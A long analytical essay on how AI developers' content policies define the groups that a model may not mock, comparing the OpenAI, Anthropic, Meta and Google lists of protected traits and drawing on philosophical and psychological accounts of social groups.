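# How AI harm policies should define the groups they protect from mockery

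## What AI policies say about whom a model may not mock

Companies that develop AI language models publish rules on what those models may write. The rules usually cover groups of people, commonly by forbidding content that demeans a protected group, meaning people who share a protected characteristic such as race or religion. Lawmakers and social media companies used lists of these characteristics long before chatbots existed. The lists now have a new use, because people ask chatbots for jokes and many jokes have a target. Mockery, meaning humour or ridicule at a target's expense, ranges from gentle teasing to contempt, and a developer has to decide in advance which targets and which kinds of mockery its model should decline.

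OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls its "formal framework for model behavior." In one sample request from the October 27, 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), a user who claims to be a short, balding computer science professor asks for a roast. The model should comply, and a polite refusal counts as a violation. The sample answer compares the professor's height to the growth of the inverse Ackermann function, which barely grows. In another request, a user who likes to taunt a kid at school for being gay has run out of ideas and wants help. The model should decline to write taunts about someone's identity and offer to help think of ways to get laughs without putting anyone down.

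### The parts of a group rule

A group rule has at least four parts, and the two requests differ in nearly all of them. But OpenAI seems to think the trait separates them, since it titles the first "Roasting based on non-protected characteristics" and the second "Request to insult a member of a protected group".

The trait is what the joke mocks, which is height and baldness in one case and sexual orientation in the other. People who share a trait are a collective, a neutral word for any set of people a joke may target, whether or not they form a group in some richer sense. Bald men and gay people are both collectives. Another part is the kind of speech. OpenAI forbids "slurs, insults, and any language that demeans or dehumanizes". Taunts are insults, whereas a roast is a genre in which the target expects insults and takes them as play. The last part is context, which includes who is asking,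 what the text is for and whether the target agreed to it. The professor volunteers, while the schoolchild is a minor who knows nothing about the conversation.

So the pair can't show how much difference the trait makes. That would require changing only the trait.

Suppose a gay professor asks a model for a roast about being gay. OpenAI gives each section of the Model Spec a level of authority, and the rule on hateful content has the highest level, "root", which neither users nor the developers who build products on the model can override. The professor's consent therefore cannot lift the rule. Whether the model may write the roast depends on whether an affectionate roast counts as an insult, which OpenAI leaves open.

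Now suppose that the child is short instead of gay. Height is not on the list, so the request falls under a different section, "Don't engage in abuse", which has only user-level authority. The model should avoid gratuitous abuse of individuals unless someone explicitly asks for it in a context that breaks no other principle. Read to the letter, the bully has explicitly asked. It is hard to believe that OpenAI wants its model to write taunts for use on a short child, and its general instructions on harm would presumably get in the way. But in that case the instructions on harm protect the child, and the list of protected groups plays no part. (Height also shades into something that is on the list. Many people would count dwarfism as a disability, and nobody has said at how many centimetres a joke about a short professor becomes a joke about a disabled one.)

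The same words can be allowed or forbidden depending on context. In its rule on extremism, OpenAI has the model quote an antisemitic slogan to a user who wants an example of propaganda and an explanation of the harm. Quoting the slogan without the critical framing is a violation. The rule on hateful content has a similar exception for "critical, analytical, or otherwise educational contexts", but it doesn't list comedy. OpenAI's exceptions to its rule on erotica and gore do include artistic contexts, so a satirist who wants to portray a bigot has clearer permission to include gore than bigotry, unless satire counts as "critical".

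### A short list and an "etc."

OpenAI lists the protected groups as "race, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability, etc." These are traits, although the list is meant to name groups. This is usually harmless, since readers will understand that "disability" refers to disabled people. But "religion" can mean either a set of beliefs, such as Catholicism, or the people who hold them, so the list doesn't make clear whether a model may ridicule Catholic doctrine.

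The list is also short. It omits ethnicity and nationality, so it covers a string of insults about Poles only through its "etc." OpenAI clearly means to cover Poles. Readers fill the gap without noticing because they have their own idea of what belongs on such a list, but this works only as long as their ideas agree.

A policy's list of protected traits is open if it ends with "etc." or a phrase like "any other trait", and closed if it names every protected trait. The traits named in an open list are only examples, so the reader has to work out what they have in common. This is not easy with OpenAI's five, which differ in kind: people are mostly born with their race, but they can leave a religion or become disabled at any age. The list also doesn't favour any group within a trait. Another sample request is for reasons to put Christians into camps, and the model should refuse it just as it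 would refuse the same request about a small sect.

OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec. An update on August 18, 2026 dealt mostly with teenagers, false premises in users' questions and how models present their own limits (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*). A larger revision followed on October 29. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI regrouped the document around values such as honesty and minimising harm, dropped most of its style rules and kept firm limits only where people need protection. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged the new one "philosophically and practically similar" to the old. An overhaul of the rule on protected groups is therefore unlikely, but the list is so short that adding one word would matter.

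OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that, under the October revision, models should "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". A list of protected groups that ends in "etc." creates many such situations.

### Two advertisements for a roommate

OpenAI comes closest to isolating the trait in two requests that don't involve jokes. In each, a user wants a classified ad for a fun, active roommate in Brooklyn. One user adds "No white people" and the other adds "No parents". These are paired prompts, identical except for the group named, which researchers also use to test models for bias.

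For the first user, OpenAI wants the model to write a friendly advertisement without the exclusion and explain that the exclusion would be discriminatory. The company calls this a safe completion, an answer that fulfills only the harmless part of a request. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote of requests that call for "refusal or extra caution"; by October it had changed this to "refusal or safe completion". For the second user, the model should write the advertisement as ordered, with "No Parents" in the headline, and a refusal is a violation.

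No obvious principle separates the two advertisements. The word "discriminatory" doesn't separate them, because "no parents" discriminates against parents in the plain sense of the word. OpenAI reserves root-level rules partly for keeping its models from breaking laws, but legality doesn't separate the advertisements either. US housing law protects families with children as well as racial groups, so a model that took its list of protected groups from that law would hesitate over both.

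Perhaps the difference is that most parents chose to have children, while nobody chooses a race. That would explain the two verdicts, but not why OpenAI also lists religion, which people do choose, or at least choose to keep.

Relevance is a better explanation. A roommate's toddler changes daily life in a two-bedroom flat, and a roommate's race does not. Somebody who writes "no parents" is probably thinking about noise. But while relevance explains who may be turned away, it is little help in deciding who may be mocked, because a joke about parents doesn't need parenthood to be relevant to anything. If relevance is why the second advertisement passes, the example doesn't show whether parents are a protected group when someone asks for ridicule.

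Contempt would also explain why OpenAI files "no white people" under hateful content and "no parents" under abuse, since the first sounds like an insult to the group it excludes in a way the second does not. But if contempt is the reason, the message matters more than the list of protected groups, and a sufficiently contemptuous advertisement about parents should fail too.

These principles give different answers for an advertisement that ends in "No Republicans." If choice matters, the model should write the line, since people choose their party. If contempt matters, the model should probably leave it out. If relevance matters, the answer depends on how much the roommates plan to talk to each other. In a section on fairness, which has root authority, OpenAI also tells the model not to discriminate by "demographic details or protected traits" when it helps users make decisions. Parenthood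 is surely a demographic detail, so if picking a roommate counts as such a decision, even the "no parents" advertisement looks doubtful under that section.

### Anthropic's Usage Policy

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a rule that differs from OpenAI's in both what it forbids and the groups it lists. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* binds customers, meaning anyone who submits inputs to the company's products, and is not a set of instructions to the model. Anthropic trains the models themselves against a "constitution" of behavioural principles, according to *SpecEval* (2025), a paper on measuring whether models follow their developers' specifications. Claude may therefore decline to write a joke that the Usage Policy permits a customer to request.

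Earlier versions of Anthropic's list of protected attributes ended with "any other identifying trait". The text as it stood in November 2026 has eight attributes (race, ethnicity, religion, national origin, gender, sexual orientation, caste and disability) and no catch-all. It is arguable whether the list is now closed, because Anthropic introduces it with "including", which normally signals examples. Readers who know the older wording will suspect that the company wanted a narrower rule, while others will read "including" in the usual way and keep adding traits.

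Anthropic forbids users to take part in or encourage "discriminatory practices or behaviors" that target a person or group because of one of these attributes. A landlord who asks Claude for a tenant screening rule that keeps out Catholics violates this ban, but a customer who asks for ten jokes about Catholics and guilt does not, on any ordinary reading of "practices". Anthropic also forbids the promotion of "hateful behavior", which it does not define and which might include a long run of vicious jokes. The policy has no clause on demeaning language about groups or on group jokes.

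Anthropic's policy protects individuals more broadly than groups, because the protection isn't limited to a list of attributes. Customers may not use Claude to shame, humiliate, bully or harass individuals, or to celebrate their suffering. The policy also bans shaming or critiquing people for their body size or shape. OpenAI's example of the short professor comes close to what that clause bans, although a roast that someone requests for themselves is hardly the humiliation Anthropic had in mind. The policy mentions satire only once, in an exception to its impersonation ban that permits "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction". A comedian who writes a fake speech for a senator can cite that exception, but one who simply ridicules the senator has to hope that the ridicule doesn't count as humiliation.

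OpenAI bars demeaning content about a protected group absolutely but lets users lift the default against insulting an individual. Anthropic bars the humiliation of any individual and has no rule against jokes at a group's expense. The difference is partly due to the two documents' different purposes, but a person who knew only one of them would still form quite a wrong picture of the other.

Anthropic's policy contains other lists besides its eight attributes. The rule on fraud and exploitation mentions age, disability and a person's "social or economic situation". The rule on surveillance prohibits systems that use biometric data to infer, among other things, race, political opinions, trade union membership or philosophical beliefs. The rule on elections forbids false or misleading information about political parties. The policy thus treats political opinion as sensitive when systems infer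 it from biometric data, but omits it from the list that governs discrimination. Whether Anthropic protects political affiliation therefore depends on the harm in question, which may be sensible, since people can need protection from one harm and not from another.

### Where the lists end

The Future of Free Speech's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (2023) compared chatbot policies with international human rights standards and found the rules on hate speech "excessively vague", in part because the companies gave too little information on whom they protect. Anthropic's list of eight attributes partly addresses this complaint, but OpenAI's list of five followed by "etc." does little to address it.

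Google and Meta both develop AI models, and their rules for human users show other ways to write the list. Google's *Hate speech*, a rule for content that users contribute, names eleven characteristics, including age, veteran status and caste, and adds any other characteristic "associated with systemic discrimination or marginalization". This leaves the list open but provides a test for additions. Whether goths belong on it depends on how societies treat them, and the answer may differ between countries. If a list ends in "etc.", readers can only judge whether a new trait resembles the named ones. "Any other identifying trait", the ending that Anthropic gave up, excludes almost nothing, since even a fondness for chess can identify a person.

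Meta's advertising standard, *Hateful Conduct*, uses a closed list of ten protected characteristics: sex, gender identity, sexual orientation, race, caste, ethnicity, national origin, religious affiliation, disability and serious disease. "Religious affiliation" is a better term than OpenAI's "religion" because it can only refer to people's membership, not to a creed. The standard also bars advertisers from attacking "people" on the basis of these traits, so the rule does not protect doctrines.

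| Text | How the list ends | Political affiliation | Caste | Age | Occupation | Immigration status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Model Spec, October 2025 | Open: "etc." | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Anthropic, rule on discrimination, November 2026 | "Including", with no catch-all | Not named | Named | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Meta, standard for advertisements | Closed | Not named | Named | Not named | Not named | Not named |
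| Google, rule for user contributions | Open, with a test of systemic discrimination | Not named | Named | Named | Not named | Not named |

None of the companies in the table names political affiliation, occupation or immigration status. Immigration status may still be partly covered, because every company except OpenAI names national origin or nationality, and a joke about immigrants is often a joke about people from a particular country. Naming caste explicitly helps because whoever applies the rule might not think of it otherwise. OpenAI would surely want its "etc." to cover Dalits, the people whom the Indian caste system places at the bottom, but someone who grew up where caste plays no role is less likely to think of them.

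A place on the list does not guarantee equal treatment either. In its more detailed rule for ordinary posts, Meta's *Hateful Conduct* forbids allegations of stupidity or mental illness against people with a protected characteristic, but allows allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation. Meta's reason is that such claims are part of political and religious debate. A user may therefore call gay people mentally ill but may not say this of Catholics, though both groups are on the list. Meta also tolerates some gendered cursing in the context of a romantic break-up. It is stricter with advertisements, where it bans slurs in every context, even those in which an ordinary post could use them. The list is therefore not an adequate summary of the rule, because it fixes only one of the rule's four parts and Meta keeps adjusting the other three.

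### How policy text reaches a model

To make a model follow a published policy, developers have to turn the text into training. They usually start by training the model to imitate example conversations, written by people or other models, in which the answers follow the policy. Graders then score the trained model's answers, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A grader can be a person but is more often another model that has been given the policy. Developers also test the result, and OpenAI released prompts that it uses for this with *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. They also use filters outside the model. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the company may respond to problematic content by issuing a warning, blocking the model from answering, or stopping the user from sharing the chat. Anthropic also has filters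 and cautions that a block does not by itself mean that the user broke a rule. Each of these stages depends on some interpretation of what "etc." includes. The person who writes the examples may treat goths as a protected group while the grader does not, and the filter may have been trained on data that never mentioned goths. A user who gets a refusal cannot tell which stage caused it. OpenAI also concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, so finding out how a model treats a given group requires testing it.

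A developer's choice of examples matters because so much of the policy's meaning comes from them. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the October 2026 version have "overdetermined answers", and so fail to teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Most of the older examples on hateful content have the same weakness. Refusing to give reasons for putting Christians into camps, or to help a school bully, doesn't require a theory of protected groups. The exception is the "no parents" advertisement, which raises a real question about the list.

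### The test cases

Cases that make sensible people hesitate are better tests. Suppose a user asks for scornful jokes that would count as demeaning if the target were a protected group, and only the target changes from one case to the next.

Mockery of religion can have three closely related targets. Catholics, like women, are a feature group, meaning people grouped by a shared trait or by how others treat them. The Catholic Church is an organised group, with roles and a way of making decisions. Catholicism is a body of belief and practice, so it isn't a collective of any kind. A joke about confession could be aimed at any of the three, and the person asking for it may not have decided which.

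US politics has the same layers. The Republican and Democratic parties are organised groups, while their voters are feature groups, tied to the parties much more loosely than the word "Republican" suggests. Socialists and socialism are also a group of people and a belief, but no single organisation could speak for all socialists. The environmental movement is harder to classify because it contains organisations but isn't one, and it has no list of members. Goths share music, clothes and often friends, and chess players share a game.

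The table gives a literal reading of each text. "Covered" means that the text protects the target from whatever the text forbids. Anthropic's text forbids discrimination but not jokes.

| Target | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta (advertisements) | Google (user contributions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholics | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| The Catholic Church | Undecided | Undecided | Probably not covered | Undecided |
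| Catholicism | Undecided | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Republican and Democratic voters | Undecided | Undecided | Not covered | Undecided |
| The two parties | Undecided | Undecided | Not covered | Undecided |
| Socialists | Undecided | Undecided | Not covered | Undecided |
| Socialism | Probably not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| The environmental movement | Undecided | Undecided | Not covered | Probably not covered |
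| Goths | Undecided | Undecided | Not covered | Undecided |
| Chess players | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Meta's column has the fewest uncertain entries because its advertising rule uses a closed list. The drawback is that the rule excludes any group not on the list, even if Meta never considered it. Goths are not listed, so if they became the victims of a hate campaign somewhere, the rule would not cover them until someone amended it.

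The Church is undecided in three columns because Anthropic and Google protect a "group" as well as individuals, and neither explains whether an institution can count as a group. With OpenAI, Catholicism is also in doubt because the word "religion" could refer to the creed. In OpenAI's example on conversion therapy, the model's reply includes a disclaimer that its criticism does not condemn "any religion or group", which suggests that a religion itself might need protection.

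Whether OpenAI's list of five traits covers voters and socialists depends on how the reader extends it. Someone who takes the traits as examples of deep personal identity will add political affiliation, because many people hold their politics as firmly as others hold a religion, while someone who takes them as the standard categories of US civil rights law will leave it out. Google's test depends less on the reader's interpretation, but its answer varies by country, which is awkward for a company with users everywhere. Socialists have faced systematic exclusion in some countries and have run the government in others.

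Chess players serve as a control. Hardly anyone believes that they need protection from jokes, so a policy that shields them has gone wrong. So has a model that writes jokes about chess players but lectures the user about goths, without a justification for the difference. Goths are harder to classify because they resemble chess players in one respect and Catholics in another. People become goths by choice, through something they enjoy, but strangers can recognise them on sight and treat them accordingly, and none of the four lists has an entry for this combination.

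## What makes a collection of people a social group

Anthropic and Google protect groups in their policies without explaining what a group is. That question belongs to social ontology, which Brian Epstein's *Social Ontology* (2025) describes as the study of the nature of the social world. Philosophers have given several incompatible answers.

An account of social groups can be too broad or too strict. Nikk Effingham identifies groups with a complicated kind of mathematical set. In *The Ontology of Social Groups*, Amie Thomasson points out that this view implies he shares social groups with Tony Blair and Genghis Khan, which Effingham accepts. An account can also be so strict that it doesn't count women as a social group. Everyday speech doesn't settle where to draw the line, because people talk about clubs, juries and families but hardly ever about "social groups".

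### Organised groups and feature groups

Katherine Ritchie, in *Does Identity Politics Reinforce Oppression?*, distinguishes organised groups, such as teams and committees, from feature groups, such as women or a racial group. She explains both in terms of social structures, which are networks of relations that depend on social facts such as rules, beliefs and habits. In a diagram of such a network, nodes stand for positions and lines for the relations between them. A political group's organising committee might have nodes for a chair, a treasurer and a social media coordinator, with a line showing that the treasurer reports to the chair. The committee exists because actual people fill these positions, so Ritchie calls an organised group a structured whole.

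A feature group is a single node in a larger structure, and many people can occupy it at once. Ritchie's example in *Finding Social Groups in Networks of Relations* is the middle class, which has more buying power than the working class and less than the upper class, and whose members face particular expectations, such as going to university. Members share a position relative to other people and need not share an inner nature. Feature groups often arise without anyone intending them, and many people mistake them, unlike committees, for facts of nature.

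A quick way to tell the two kinds of group apart is to ask whether the group has founders or employees. Ritchie gives the example of Black Lives Matter, which has founders, chapters and full-time staff, whereas women as a group have none of these.

The best argument for including structure in an account of groups is that simpler views get membership wrong. Ritchie (2013), in *What are groups?*, lists six features that any theory of groups should capture and argues that four rival views each miss at least one. The view that a group is just the set of its members can't explain how a committee changes its members, since a set cannot. Exactly the same people might also be the deacons of a town's Baptist church and the members of its Better Business Bureau. They would form one set but two groups, because the two structures differ.

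Vacancies are a problem for Ritchie's view that an organised group exists only while people occupy the positions in its structure. When a pope dies, the most important position in the Catholic Church stays empty for some weeks, but nobody thinks the Church stops existing during that time. Ritchie could answer, correctly, that the Church's structure includes rules for the vacancy. But a theorist could define a structure to allow almost any gap.

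Feature groups have the opposite problem, since nearly anything seems to qualify. Chess depends on rules, and rules are social facts, so chess players appear to occupy a node just as women do. Ritchie (2020), in *Social Structures and the Ontology of Social Groups*, wants a theory on which not every arbitrary collection is a group, but this doesn't exclude chess players, who aren't an arbitrary collection. She does distinguish identities from roles. Being an opera singer or a doctor affects a person's life, but it doesn't change how others treat them from one setting to the next the way race and gender do. This is a difference in social salience, the degree to which perceived membership of a group shapes how people treat someone across many settings. Salience matters a good deal to the case for protection, but a collection with little of it may still be a group.

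### Four profiles in place of two types

Epstein (2017), in *What are social groups?*, argues that the division into organised groups and feature groups fails because nobody can say what counts as a feature. If any property counts, then sitting on Microsoft's board is a feature, and every organised group is also a feature group. If only intrinsic properties count, meaning those a person has regardless of their surroundings, then races and genders are not feature groups, because they depend on history and on other people.

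He also objects to conditions that Ritchie placed on organised groups in earlier papers, where she held that their members choose to belong and have collective intentions. Workers on a slave plantation had places in a strict hierarchy and no choice about it. Legislatures are organised too, and their members spend much of their time working against each other. (So do the members of most political parties.)

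Even an uncontroversial feature leaves questions open. If every goth gave up the style in 2030 and teenagers revived it in 2040, the style alone wouldn't determine whether the new goths belonged to the old group or had started another. Epstein argues that the answer differs between kinds of groups, and that a theorist has to describe each kind separately. He proposes four profiles for doing so.

The construction profile covers how a group of a given kind begins, how it continues, who makes it up at a given time, and what makes it the same group as before. The extra essentials are the powers, rights, duties and norms that come with the kind but play no part in constructing the group. For example, a ceremony or signed papers create a married couple, and the legal rights of marriage are extra essentials. Epstein mentions two Massachusetts transport boards that always have the same members but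 are separate boards because each has its own powers.

The anchor profile gives the facts that make these conditions the right ones. Tufts University's faculty committees have their election rules because the faculty enacted them, while the conditions for belonging to a band of street musicians grew out of long practice. The last profile, the accident profile, covers anything else worth knowing about the group, such as its size or wealth. Epstein doesn't apply the template to a political party or a religious population, but it is easy enough to fill in for either.

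| Profile | The Republican Party | Catholics |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | Activists founded it in 1854, and it lasts as long as its organisation does. Officers and delegates hold defined positions, and many states let voters register as members. | No single founding act created this population. The Church counts people it has baptised or received, and pollsters count people who call themselves Catholic. |
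| Extra essentials | It can nominate candidates and adopt a platform. Its chair and delegates have duties. | By the Church's count, members have duties such as attending Sunday Mass. By the pollsters' count they have none. |
| Anchor | Party rules, state election laws and custom | Church law, or the habits of survey researchers |
| Accident | Its current platform, its donors, the age of its voters | Where they live, how they vote, how guilty they feel |

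The column on Catholics keeps splitting because it describes two groups, people baptised into the Church and people who hold its beliefs. An atheist whose parents had her baptised belongs only to the first. A model that declines to demean Catholics rarely has to choose between the two groups, but it would if someone asked for jokes about people who left the Church.

The party's platform is an accidental property because the party has changed its position on trade more than once and remained the same party. Most jokes about either group are also about accidental properties. Jokes about Catholic guilt are an example, since nobody has to feel guilty to be a Catholic and many Catholics don't.

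Epstein's general definition of a social group is very broad, covering anything "constituted by and only by people", but it excludes corporations, universities, nations and laws. The Catholic Church is probably not a group either, because it has property and legal standing much like a university, and the Republican Party is doubtful for the same reason. The college of cardinals and the Republican Party's national committee do qualify.

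Thomasson objects that such a definition does little to explain why some collections of people are groups and others are not. Epstein agrees that it puts few limits on what counts as a group. He thinks theorists do more harm by overlooking kinds of groups than by counting too many, which is reasonable in metaphysics. But with a definition this broad, the word "group" will do almost nothing to determine whom a content policy protects.

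### Joint commitment, affinity and conferral

Margaret Gilbert has a much narrower idea of a group. As Thomasson summarises *On Social Facts* (1989), people form a group, or "plural subject", when each expresses a commitment to pursuing a goal together, on condition that the others do the same, and all of them know this. The result is a joint commitment. Gilbert's best-known example is two people walking together. If one of them turns off without a word, the other is entitled to complain, whereas a stranger who happened to be walking alongside is not.

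The account is good at explaining claims about what a group believes, intends or is to blame for. A political party can break a promise because its members have committed themselves to acting as one. Socialists as a whole have made no such commitment, and they have never made a promise as a group.

Thomasson observes that Gilbert's account leaves out races, genders and families. A policy that borrowed Gilbert's definition would protect a book club, because its members have agreed to read the book, but would not protect women. Thomasson doesn't regard this as a refutation, because Gilbert wanted a concept for assigning responsibility and the definition provides one.

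In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young distinguished social groups, such as women, from aggregates and associations. An aggregate is any classification of people by an attribute, such as eye colour or the street they live on. An association is an institution that people form and join, such as a club, church or political party. Members of a social group have an affinity with one another because they share a way of life or similar experiences that set them apart from at least one other group.

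Young's main argument is that people exist before the associations they join, whereas a social group helps to make its members who they are. A person chooses to join a chess club, but most Catholics were Catholic before they were old enough to choose. This would explain why ridicule of a social group can feel like ridicule of oneself, while ridicule of a club usually doesn't.

Goths are a hard case for Young because they choose the clothes and the music, yet may say that they were discovering something about themselves. They might still qualify as a group, since Young allowed that people can leave groups and enter new ones. Women are a hard case too. Ritchie notes that in 1994 Young distinguished a "series", whose members merely share a social position, from a group, whose members identify with each other and affirm common values. Many women don't do this. Ritchie counts both series and groups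 as feature groups and sees no deep difference between them.

The philosopher Ásta holds that membership in a social group depends on other people. According to Ritchie's description of Ásta's *Categories We Live By*, others confer identities such as gender, sexuality and disability, and an identity consists in constraints and enablements. Enablements include access to a reserved parking space, and constraints include being assumed less credible when speaking. Ásta compares conferral to an umpire's call in baseball. The umpire tries to judge where the ball went, but the pitch counts as a strike because the umpire called it one.

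History gives this view some support. *Entitativity and Group Perception* (2010), a review of psychological research, retells an example from Rothbart and Taylor. Christians once regarded Jews as people who had not accepted Christianity, and treated converts like any other Christians. During the Spanish Inquisition, they treated converts as a separate group and persecuted them. The Nazis later defined Jews as a race, based on parentage. Sincere converts had the same beliefs in each period, but other people put them in a different group each time.

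Ásta's account has trouble with group members whom nobody knows to be members. Suppose a Catholic has never mentioned her religion at work. Her colleagues confer nothing on her, so on Ásta's account she seems to lack the identity in that office. If they tell contemptuous jokes about Catholics at lunch, she will surely still feel that the jokes are about her. Conferral explains well how a group becomes a target, but it leaves out some of the people who get hurt.

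### Group concepts and norms

Thomasson asks what a person would lack without any concepts of groups. Such a person would not know whom to obey, whom to ask for help or what others expected of her. Thomasson concludes that these concepts serve to structure life together through norms, which are expectations about how to behave and how to treat others. People form a social group when norms unite them, and she describes several ways this can happen.

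Internal norms govern how members behave. They cover nearly everything in an Amish community and very little in a book club. Structuring norms assign different duties to different positions, such as priest, organist and bishop. External norms govern how outsiders treat members. One of Thomasson's examples is the norm that makes it more acceptable to interrupt a woman than a man. Norms in her sense can be unjust, and people can follow them without noticing. The Catholic Church typically has all three kinds, while a secret society has no external norms because outsiders don't know who belongs to it.

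The account has the great advantage of covering both courts and races while excluding people with hazel eyes, because nobody expects anything in particular of them. It also allows groups to form and disappear. Left-handed people are not a social group in the United States today, but Thomasson thinks they could be one in a society that took left-handedness as a sign of being in league with the devil. "Quadroon", a word for someone with one African grandparent, named a group with its own legal position in the slaveholding South. That group no longer exists because the norms that applied to it are gone.

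Mockery raises a problem for this account that Thomasson doesn't discuss. In many places people consider it acceptable to tease a man about his baldness but not about his skin colour. That is an expectation about how to treat bald men, so the account appears to make them a social group after all, because others may tease them.

Thomasson could reply that a single weak norm doesn't unite anybody. She does say that some groups matter more than others, because many important norms cluster around religion, race and gender, while a book club has only a few, which apply at set times. This seems right, but then the number and importance of the norms matter more than whether the people count as a group.

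### How far people see a collection as one unit

Psychologists have studied which collections ordinary people regard as groups. They call the relevant quality "entitativity", a word Donald Campbell coined in 1958 for the degree to which something has the nature of an entity. A plainer name is "perceived unity".

*Varieties of groups and the perception of group entitativity* (Lickel, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) reports studies in which participants in California and Poland rated 40 collections of people, from a family to people at a bus stop, on a nine-point scale for how much each was a group. They also rated eight properties of each collection, such as how much its members interact, and sorted the 40 into piles by similarity. The ratings and the piles produced much the same types. In a third study, students at Indiana University listed 12 groups of their own, and similar types appeared.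 *A Group By Any Other Name* (Hamilton, Sherman and Castelli, 2002) gives the average ratings from one of the analyses.

| Type | Examples | Perceived unity | Interaction | Importance to members | Ease of joining and leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimacy groups | Family, close friends | 6.79 | 8.22 | 8.24 | 2.87 |
| Task groups | Committee, jury | 6.34 | 6.57 | 6.53 | 4.64 |
| Social categories | Women, Jews, Americans | 4.47 | 4.21 | 5.70 | 3.72 |
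| Loose associations | Neighbours, people who like classical music | 4.66 | 4.64 | 4.68 | 6.01 |
| Transitory groups | People at a bus stop | 2.31 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 8.41 |

A collection of people seemed most like a group when its members interacted, cared about belonging, resembled each other, and shared goals and outcomes. Its size and age made hardly any difference. Loose associations averaged slightly higher than social categories in this analysis, although Hamilton and colleagues rank them the other way around in their text.

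Women and Jews, whom content policies usually protect, belong to a type of group that scores well below juries on perceived unity and about level with people who like classical music. Perceived unity is therefore a poor guide to which groups need protection, even if it captures the everyday sense of "group" well.

The types also seem to affect people who aren't thinking about groups. Sherman, Castelli and Hamilton showed participants 60 male faces for three seconds each, with labels such as "jury member", "French" or "Presbyterian", and then tested their memory for the labels. They expected participants to confuse a Frenchman with a Presbyterian more often than with a juror, and they took the results as evidence that people distinguish the types spontaneously. *A Novel Approach to the Evaluation of Groups* (Barbedor, Scheider and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which children of five and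 six already made such distinctions, as well as researchers who dispute that social categories seem less unified than other groups. Its examples of social categories include vegetarians, musicians and politicians, so the type includes both people whom most policies protect and people whom none of them protect.

Perceived unity still matters because it affects how much a joke about one member reflects on the others. *Entitativity and Group Perception* describes experiments by Crawford, Sherman and Hamilton in which participants inferred a trait from one member's behaviour and later mistakenly attributed it to other members. They did this most when the group seemed unified. A joke about one dishonest juror therefore presumably harms the other jurors more than a joke about one rude opera fan harms other opera fans.

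Political labels may carry more of this risk than their absence from the lists suggests. The same review reports that "Republicans" and "liberals" were among the most unified social categories in a study by Haslam, Rothschild and Ernst. The review treats parties as a mixture of types. They have goals and an organisation, like task groups, but they are as large as social categories and most of their supporters never meet.

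### The test cases by kind

None of these writers discusses all ten test cases, so most entries in the table are inferences from their definitions. The last column gives the nearest type in the research on perceived unity.

| Target | Ritchie | Epstein | Gilbert | Young | Ásta | Thomasson | Perceived unity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholics | Feature group | Group | Not a group | Social group | Where others treat them as Catholics | Group | Social category |
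| The Catholic Church | Organised group | Probably not a group | Probably a group | Association | Does not apply | Group | Task group, but very large |
| Catholicism | Not a group | Not a group | Not a group | Not a group | Does not apply | Not a group | None |
| Republican and Democratic voters | Feature groups | Groups | Not groups | Aggregates, or social groups where politics is a way of life | Where others treat them by party | Probably groups | Social category |
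| The two parties | Organised groups | Doubtful | Groups | Associations | Does not apply | Groups | Between task group and social category |
| Socialists | Feature group | Group | Not a group | Unclear | Where others treat them as socialists | Probably a group | Social category |
| Socialism | Not a group | Not a group | Not a group | Not a group | Does not apply | Not a group | None |
| The environmental movement | Contains organised groups | Doubtful | Only its organisations | Unclear | Activists, where others recognise them | Probably a group | Unclear |
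| Goths | Feature group | Group | Not a group | Probably a social group | Often, because strangers recognise them | Group | Social category or loose association |
| Chess players | Feature group, loosely | Group | Only clubs and teams | Aggregate, though a club is an association | Rarely | Group only in a weak sense | Loose association |

Institutions and creeds are marked "Does not apply" in Ásta's column because she explains what gives a person a social identity, and they are not people. The environmental movement's row is the vaguest because the movement might be a network of organisations or a coalition of people with different aims, and its classification depends on which it is.

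Catholicism and socialism are the easiest rows to classify because neither consists of people, which even Epstein's definition requires of a group. People can believe in socialism, argue for it and vote for it, but they can't be parts of it. A rule that protects only groups therefore doesn't protect an ideology or a creed. OpenAI's "religion" may cover Catholic doctrine, but not because the doctrine is a group. A joke about socialism may still be a disguised joke about socialists, in which case it targets a group.

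The other rows give less support to using the word "group" to decide who gets protection. A chess club is a group for Ritchie, Gilbert and Thomasson, though Young would call it an association. It has officers, its members have committed themselves to a shared activity, and norms govern how they behave. Political parties fit these definitions nearly as well. Women, who are on every developer's list, are not a group in Gilbert's sense and only partly one in Young's later sense. So a rule that protected all groups, and only groups, could protect a chess club from mockery but not women, depending on which definition the developer used.

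Thomasson advises deciding what a concept of a group is for before choosing one. Gilbert's concept is for assigning responsibility. A rule about demeaning jokes has to identify people who are treated badly because of what others take them to be, and Ásta's conferral and Thomasson's external norms suit that better. Gilbert's concept still helps the rule distinguish a political party, which can make decisions and deserve ridicule for them, from Catholics as a whole, who have never made a decision together.

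## What gives a group a claim to protection

AI developers who have defined social groups must still decide which ones to protect from ridicule. Lawmakers who ban hate speech face the same problem, and legal philosophers have studied it for longer than AI developers have. Alexander Brown, in *The “Who?” Question in the Hate Speech Debate* (2016), takes Britain's offences of stirring up hatred as his main example. Parliament banned stirring up racial hatred in 1965, religious hatred in 2006 and hatred on grounds of sexual orientation in 2008. When Brown wrote, it had created no such offence for disability or age, although British law banned discrimination on both grounds. Brown asks what could justify a list like this. Answering that the law should cover protected characteristics would be circular, since a protected characteristic is just one that the law ought to cover.

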